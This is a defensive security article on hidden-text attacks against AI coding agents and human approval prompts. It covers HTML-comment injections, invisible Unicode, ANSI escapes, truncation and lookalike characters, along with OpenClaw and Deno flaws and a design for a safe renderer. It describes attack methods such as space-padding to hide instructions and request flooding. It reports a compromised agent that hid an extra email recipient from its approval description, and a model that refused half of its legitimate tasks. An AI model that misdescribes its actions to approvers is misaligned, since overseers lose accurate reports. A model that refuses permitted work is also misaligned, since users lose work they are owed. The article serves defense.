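Removing invisible text can also hide evidence. If someone asks an agent to check a file for invisible text, and a filter has already deleted it from the model's input, the agent will find nothing. A compiler or an agent without the filter will still receive the original. Replacing the invisible characters with visible escapes is better for this kind of review, because both the person and the model can then see what is in the file.

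Software can reveal hidden characters and let the user decide what to do about them. GitHub warns about hidden Unicode on its website, and Embrace The Red wrote a scanner that checks skills for it. People need to see the same text as the model, but tool descriptions shown for approval have sometimes differed from what the model received. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) also showed that terminal color codes can hide part of a tool's output from the user.

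HTML comments need a separate filter. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which works on coding tasks for users, removes them from the text it receives. To see how well this works, Nakibly and Babo gave five models the 43 attacks from issues and proposed changes, first with the comments and then without. The models could request actions, but the test did not carry them out. The first three columns of results are for the original text:

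| Model | Followed the attack | Pointed it out | Gave no answer | Gave no answer after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

All eight successful attacks were on GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest model in the test, and removing the comments stopped them all. The other four models resisted, but the result still matters because small, fast models are a natural choice for sorting every new issue on a busy project. Each model gave only one response per attack, and real agents may have other defenses.

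The same table shows that Opus refused to answer about half the items, which blocked the attacks but also left the legitimate work undone. An attacker who only wanted to stop a project's agent from handling bug reports could exploit this. Pointing out the hidden instruction and continuing with the task, as Sonnet often did, is more useful if the model does it reliably.

Removing comments also removes the instructions that many projects put in them for their own agents. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping what the project's own members and bots write. An agent would then have to check who wrote each comment, because anyone can copy the format of a project's hidden messages.

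Filtering by author would not have stopped the jqwik sentence if the filter accepted the output of the project's own tests. An agent tool could run the output through a terminal emulator and give the model only what remains on the screen. This would remove the sentence, but also any useful error message that a progress display had overwritten.

Limiting what an agent can do helps even when a filter misses a hidden instruction. Nakibly and Babo point out that an agent that sorts issues needs to read and label them, but does not need a token that can change the project's code.

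## Showing pending commands for approval in AI agent tools

Many tools ask a person for approval before an AI agent runs a command. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval during a task. But an approval prompt is displayed text, so invisible characters, lookalike letters and terminal escape sequences can lead a person to approve one command while the agent runs another.

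### From proposal to execution

A program usually receives its command as a list of strings called arguments, the first of which names the program. For `echo red blue`, the list is `echo`, `red` and `blue`. An approval prompt has to turn this list back into text a person can read.

OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, can run commands on its owner's computers. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes what happens to a command meant for a separate computer, in roughly these steps:

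1. The language model proposes a command.
2. OpenClaw prepares a plan with the exact arguments, the working directory and details of the session, and stores it with the approval request.
3. The owner's apps display the request.
4. The owner allows the command once, allows it permanently or denies it.
5. After approval, OpenClaw runs the stored plan. If the command, directory or session in the final request no longer matches the plan, OpenClaw refuses to run it.

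The stored plan prevents substitution after approval, but the owner can still make the wrong decision if step 3 displays the plan incorrectly. The displayed text should come from the stored arguments, not from the model's description of them.

Kodathala and colleagues tested this with a simulated email. The user asked for a report to be sent to their boss, and a compromised agent added a hidden copy to another address. When the agent wrote the description in the approval prompt, it left out the extra recipient, and all 15 language models acting as approvers allowed the email. When the prompt came from the stored action instead, all 15 refused.

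With prompts built from the stored action, the models caught 98% of the study's other attacks, up from 30%. They also refused 16% of harmless but similar actions, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. Kodathala and colleagues did not test people, so these figures do not measure how often a human approver would notice an attack.

### A different display for every command

Their paper also states the main requirement for a prompt: two different actions must never produce the same display. For a command, this means:

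```
If command A ≠ command B, then display(A) ≠ display(B)
```

Several common ways of tidying text break this rule:

| Change before display | Two commands that then look the same |
|---|---|
| Join the arguments with spaces | `touch` with the single argument `red blue`, and `touch` with `red` and `blue` |
| Trim spaces | `echo`, and a program whose name is `echo` with a space at the end |
| Remove invisible characters | `echo red`, and `echo re\u{200B}d` |
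| Show only the first 240 characters | Any two commands that differ only after that point |

Even in the harmless example in the first row, the two commands have different results. The program `touch` creates empty files, so one command creates a file called "red blue" and the other creates two files.

Escaping can ensure that different commands are displayed differently because it replaces characters without losing information. If a program can rebuild the exact arguments from the displayed text, no two commands share the same display. Developers can test this automatically by rendering many commands, decoding the results and comparing them with the originals.

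Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, recommends that the tool descriptions people approve be "byte-faithful, not merely visually plausible." Printing the raw bytes would not achieve this, since a renderer draws nothing for many of them.

A display can pass the automatic test and still mislead a person. If a prompt prints `port` with a Cyrillic o, a program can still recover the correct code points, but a reader sees the ordinary Latin word. The prompt therefore needs a separate warning for lookalike characters.

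### OpenClaw's fixes in 2026

OpenClaw fixed several prompts during 2026 that broke this requirement. The advisories for three of them give these details:

| Flaw | Cause | Affected versions | Fixed in | Severity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-26320 | The preview stopped after 240 characters | 2026.2.6 to 2026.2.13 | 2026.2.14 | 7.1 |
| GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq | The display text lost spaces at the ends of arguments | Up to 2026.2.24 | 2026.2.25 | 4.8 or 8.8 |
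| CVE-2026-35651 | Tool titles could contain terminal escape sequences | 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24 | 2026.3.28 | 4.3 |

The 7.1 uses a newer version of the scoring system than the other scores, so it is not directly comparable.

CVE-2026-26320 affected OpenClaw's Mac app. A web link could open the app with a message for the agent, and the app asked the user to confirm before running it. According to Mondoo, a security company, the confirmation showed only the first 240 characters, but the agent received the whole message. A message could begin with "Say hello", continue with 231 spaces and then give another instruction. The user would see only "Say hello" and blank space.

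GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes a trailing-space flaw in OpenClaw's command approval prompt. OpenClaw trimmed each argument to create the display text and used that text to identify the approval, but it ran the command with the untrimmed arguments. A file name can end in a space on many systems, so a person could approve `echo` and OpenClaw could run a different program named `echo` plus a space.

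GitHub scores this flaw 4.8, assuming that an attack is difficult, needs a person's involvement and affects only data integrity. GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) scores it 8.8, assuming that an attack is easy, needs nobody's involvement and can also expose data or stop the system. GitHub's view of the difficulty seems more realistic, because the attacker needs a matching approval. But GitLab's view of the harm is more convincing, because a program running with the user's permissions can normally read the user's files too.

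CVE-2026-35651 affected the approval prompts that OpenClaw showed in a terminal. The prompts included the title of the tool that the agent wanted to use, and this title could contain ANSI escape sequences that changed what the terminal displayed. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw has ACP CLI approval prompt ANSI escape sequence injection* (2026), the fix removes these sequences from titles before they reach the prompt or the permission log. It also recognizes the full range of CSI commands, which OpenClaw's earlier filter did not.

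The same advisory gives the fixed version as 2026.3.25 in its text and 2026.3.28 in its package data. The text dates from when 2026.3.24 was the latest release, so the developers probably expected to number the next one 2026.3.25. GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw has ACP CLI approval prompt ANSI escape sequence injection* (2026) lists only 2026.3.28, which is the safer version to require.

Another fix dealt with invisible characters. OpenClaw's *Security*, a change to its source code, makes the prompt replace Unicode's format characters with visible escapes. In the accompanying test, a script name contains a zero-width space:

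```
Stored:     bash safe<U+200B>.sh
Displayed:  bash safe\u{200B}.sh
```

Only the display text changes. The stored plan keeps the raw character, so an approved command still runs the file it names. This method is better than removing the character, because the prompt would then show `safe.sh`, which could be the name of another file.

Some of OpenClaw's display flaws needed no special characters, because the prompt shortened a long command or showed only part of one. *Node-host approvals could show misleading shell payloads instead of the executed argv* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) describes a fix that is still relevant to hidden text. Since version 2026.3.11, an approval applies to the exact argument list, and any simplified version of the command is only an extra preview.

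### Deno's earlier prompts

Deno, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, had similar problems before most AI agent tools existed. It can ask the user for permission when a program tries to read a file or start another program. Between January 2023 and early 2024, Deno's developers fixed three flaws that made it possible to fake these prompts.

In the earliest case, a program could replace Deno's permission prompt after it appeared. GitLab Advisory Database's *Deno is vulnerable to race condition via interactive permission prompt spoofing* (2023) explains that another thread, a part of the program running at the same time, could clear the screen and write an unrelated question, but the user's answer would still go to Deno's hidden request. CVE Program's *CVE-2023-22499* lists version 1.29.3 as the fix.

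In the next flaw, CVE-2023-28446, Deno did not filter terminal escape sequences from the name of a program it was about to start, so the name could erase and replace the first two lines of the permission prompt. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2023-28446* lists versions from 1.8.0 up to, but not including, 1.31.2 as vulnerable. CVE Program's *Deno is vulnerable to interactive `run` permission prompt spoofing* (2023) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8.

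Deno then removed escape sequences from the prompt, but this led to CVE-2024-27936. According to JuliaLang's *Deno's `deno_runtime` vulnerable to interactive permission prompt spoofing via improper ANSI stripping*, Deno still used the original text when granting access. A malformed sequence could make the filter delete part of a file path, so the prompt showed one file while the program gained access to another. NVD's *CVE-2024-27936* lists version 1.41.0 as the fix and gives the flaw the same rating as CVE-2023-28446 on every factor.

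Removing terminal escape sequences is less risky in OpenClaw's tool titles than in Deno's file paths, because a title does not determine what runs. But removing them can make two different titles identical. Escaping the sequences instead would keep the titles distinct.

### Building a safe renderer

A safe renderer starts with the stored argument list. It puts each argument on its own line and inside quotation marks, so that `"red blue"` cannot look like two arguments. It then goes through the code points and decides how to show each one:

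| Code points | What the renderer shows |
|---|---|
| Visible letters, digits, punctuation and symbols | The character itself |
| Backslash and quotation mark | The character with a backslash before it |
| Control characters, including ESC, tabs and line breaks | A visible escape |
| Format characters and all other default-ignorable characters | A visible escape |
| Line separators, and every kind of space except the ordinary one | A visible escape |
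| Private-use and unassigned code points | A visible escape |
| Bytes that are not valid UTF-8 | The byte's value, such as `\x{FF}` |

Doubling every backslash in the original text removes an ambiguity in OpenClaw's original fix. OpenClaw's function displayed a zero-width space as `\u{200B}` but left the eight visible characters `\u{200B}` unchanged, so a file name containing either one looked the same. If the renderer doubles the original backslashes, the visible characters appear as `\\u{200B}` and only the hidden character appears as `\u{200B}`.

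The table needs three additions, all of which the renderer should escape. The first is the Braille pattern with no dots, U+2800, which is blank even though Unicode classes it as an ordinary symbol. The second is any combining mark at the start of an argument, because it could attach to the opening quotation mark. The third is the non-ASCII characters in any argument that NFC normalization would change, because two spellings of é can look the same but name different files on Linux.

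Ordinary spaces between words are usually harmless, but a run of them can push text out of view, and a space at the end of a name can go unseen. The renderer can show spaces at the start or end of an argument, and any run of five or more, as a count, such as `\s{40}` for 40 spaces. The renderer should never shorten the text that follows.

An approval prompt needs to escape even a single space from another writing system. The ideographic space, U+3000, is common in Chinese and Japanese text, and a reader may mistake it for a break between arguments. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's Codex that let attackers put commands in GitHub branch names and disguise them with ideographic spaces.

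The renderer also has to control text direction. With capitals standing for Hebrew letters, a command that copies one file to another could look like this on a single line:

```
Stored:     cp RED BLUE
Displayed:  cp EULB DER
```

Someone reading from left to right would mistake the destination for the source. If the tool shows one argument per line, each argument is its own paragraph and cannot swap places with its neighbor. On a web page, the tool can instead put each argument in an element with its own direction. Text in the command cannot override this separation, because the renderer has already escaped any bidirectional controls.

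Two different names can still look identical when a single argument mixes right-to-left letters and digits, as in the earlier example with an alef and a 1. For such names, the renderer can compare skeletons or list the code points in stored order.

The renderer can check for lookalikes by looking for mixed scripts in each part of a name, then comparing the whole name with those of installed programs and nearby files. It should show an explanation of any match beside the argument and leave the argument unchanged. A font that clearly distinguishes capital I from lowercase l also helps. A separate OpenClaw code change, *Exec approvals*, displayed commands forwarded to chat apps in a monospaced font so that people could check them more safely.

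After approval, the tool should pass the stored argument list directly to the operating system without trimming, normalizing or rejoining the arguments. If any argument has changed, the tool should ask for approval again. For a shell script, the list may be `bash`, `-c` and the whole script as one argument. The renderer must show all of that script, because the shell will interpret it again. If the renderer breaks a long script over several lines, it should mark the start of each line so that the script cannot imitate another part of the prompt.

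### The renderer on an echo command

Take a command with four arguments after `echo`. Here is the stored list, with the hidden characters and the Cyrillic o written as escapes:

| Argument | Stored text | What is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `red\u{200B}` | A zero-width space |
| 2 | `blue\u{FE00}` | A variation selector |
| 3 | `p\u{43E}rt` | A Cyrillic o |
| 4 | `отчёт.txt\u{20}` | A space at the end |

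The fourth argument is a normal Russian file name, "report.txt", except for the final space. A prompt that simply joins the arguments would show:

```
echo red blue port отчёт.txt
```

Nothing looks wrong. The safe renderer would show:

```
Program     "echo"
Argument 1  "red\u{200B}"
Argument 2  "blue\u{FE00}"
Argument 3  "port"    Warning: the o is Cyrillic (U+043E)
Argument 4  "отчёт.txt\s{1}"
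```

The Russian word is still readable, and the person can see all four oddities. If the person approves, the tool passes the original strings to `echo`, including the hidden characters but without the quotation marks, escapes and warning that the renderer added.

### Why a filter for format characters is not enough

With OpenClaw's original filter, the prompt would have shown only one of the four oddities:

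```
echo red\u{200B} blue port отчёт.txt
```

That filter searched for Unicode's format category. Unicode puts every code point in exactly one general category, but records whether it is default-ignorable as a separate property. Many invisible characters therefore belong to other categories:

| Code point | Category | Default-ignorable? | Found by a format filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space, U+200B | Format | Yes | Yes |
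| Tag character for a, U+E0061 | Format | Yes | Yes |
| Variation selector, U+FE00 | Nonspacing mark | Yes | No |
| Hangul filler, U+3164 | Other letter | Yes | No |
| Unassigned code point U+E0080 | Unassigned | Yes | No |
| ESC, U+001B | Control | No | No |
| Ideographic space, U+3000 | Space separator | No | No |
| Arabic number sign, U+0600 | Format | No | Yes |

GlassWorm's hidden program consisted entirely of variation selectors, so a format filter would have missed all 6,492 of them.

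The last row shows the opposite error. The Arabic number sign has a visible form, but the filter escapes it because of its category.

Checking only for default-ignorable characters would also fail, because it would miss ESC, tabs and unusual spaces. A renderer needs to run both tests and check for the other groups in the earlier table. OpenClaw's developers later extended their filter to the Hangul filler, three related blanks and line breaks.

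### What current agent tools do

Anthropic's Claude Code had a similar problem until August 2026. *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) reports that tabs or invisible Unicode characters could hide part of a command in the approval dialog. The August 6 release fixed this and a separate flaw that let a command hide part of itself from Claude Code's automatic permission checks. Ishikawa does not say whether the dialog now escapes the characters or handles them another way.

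In April 2025, Trail of Bits found that Claude Code version 0.2.76 did not filter terminal escape sequences from tool descriptions or tool output.

Codex's prompt asks "Would you like to run the following command?" and shows the command below. OpenAI's *fix* changes that prompt, and the expected display for one test includes all three lines of a short Python command. The prompt can also offer to stop asking about commands that start with particular text, which *fix* shortens if it is long. This could hide the part that limits the permission. In *Approval only showing start of command*, one user had complained that Codex displayed only the part before `&&`, which joins two commands.

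According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex can request approval before using a connected app in a way that has side effects, and always does if the app labels the action destructive. This rule determines whether a person sees a prompt, but not whether the prompt shows every character.

None of this shows how Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot or Cursor display invisible characters in a pending command. A fix in one product is weak evidence about another, since each may use its own code to display the approval prompt.

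Agent tools also vary in whether they run exactly what the person approved. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that carries out an agent's actions, and could test the link between approval and execution in eight. In four of those eight, something such as a hook (extra code that the runtime calls) or an altered history could change the action after approval, so even a perfect display would not have protected users.

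### Keeping non-Latin names readable

A tool could avoid most of these decisions by escaping everything outside ASCII. This would expose the Cyrillic o in `port`, but it would also turn the Russian file name from the example into this:

```
\u{43E}\u{442}\u{447}\u{451}\u{442}.txt
```

If an approval prompt escaped every non-ASCII character, a Russian speaker could not tell from a Cyrillic file name whether the agent was about to open the right report. Different names would always look different in theory, but many people would approve commands without reading the names. It is more useful to print visible letters normally and flag suspicious names.

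Zero-width joiners and non-joiners are harder to handle. If the Persian words from the earlier example, be-ruz and Behrooz, were both file names, removing the non-joiner from the display could lead a person to approve the deletion of the wrong file. Escaping it keeps the names distinct but puts `\u{200C}` in the middle of a word.

A renderer could print the non-joiner normally where it separates two letters that would otherwise connect. The two Persian words would then look different without an escape. The Unicode Consortium's rules for names define this context precisely and define others for Indic scripts. The renderer would escape a non-joiner anywhere else, including between two Latin letters.

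That exception is safe only if the prompt displays the script correctly. Some terminals do not connect Arabic letters, so both words could look the same there. The renderer should show the escape in those terminals.

Another option is to print an affected argument twice, once as normal text and once with escapes. This would be too cluttered for a whole source file, but an approval prompt often contains only one command. The normal version makes the argument easy to read, and the escaped version shows exactly what it contains. The escaped version should come first or be equally prominent, so that a person does not approve the command after reading only the normal version, which can be misleading.

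Emoji create a smaller version of the same problem, because a red heart in a file name would appear with `\u{FE0F}` after it. Most people could ignore the extra characters, but users who saw them constantly would learn to ignore other escapes too.

### What escaping cannot solve

An accurate display of `bash build.sh` does not show what `build.sh` does. When OpenClaw creates an approval request, it tries to record the script's contents, and it refuses to run the command if the script changes before execution. It also denies the command if it cannot identify exactly one local file. These checks prevent someone from replacing the script after approval, but the approver still has to open the script to see what it does. OpenClaw describes its file check as "best-effort" because a program can load other files in ways the check does not cover.

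A command can also be fully visible but hard to understand, as with the Base64 text in some ClickFix scams. A renderer could label text that looks encoded, or show a decoded copy, but it could not do this for every encoding.

A tool that forwards its approval prompts to a chat app may deliberately mask passwords and access tokens so that other people in the chat cannot read them. Two commands that differ only in their tokens then look the same, and the approver cannot tell them apart. The tool can reduce this problem by masking only the token and stating which account it belongs to.

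If someone chooses "always allow" for a program, later commands that match the rule run without being shown for approval, including any with hidden characters. The tool therefore has to check the command itself for suspicious characters and ask for approval again if it finds one.

People may also receive too many approval requests to read each one carefully. Kodathala and colleagues found that none of the seven runtimes they could test limited how many approval requests an agent could make in a single run. Flooding the approver with requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time even against their own safer design. The approver was simulated, so the rate for real people could be quite different.
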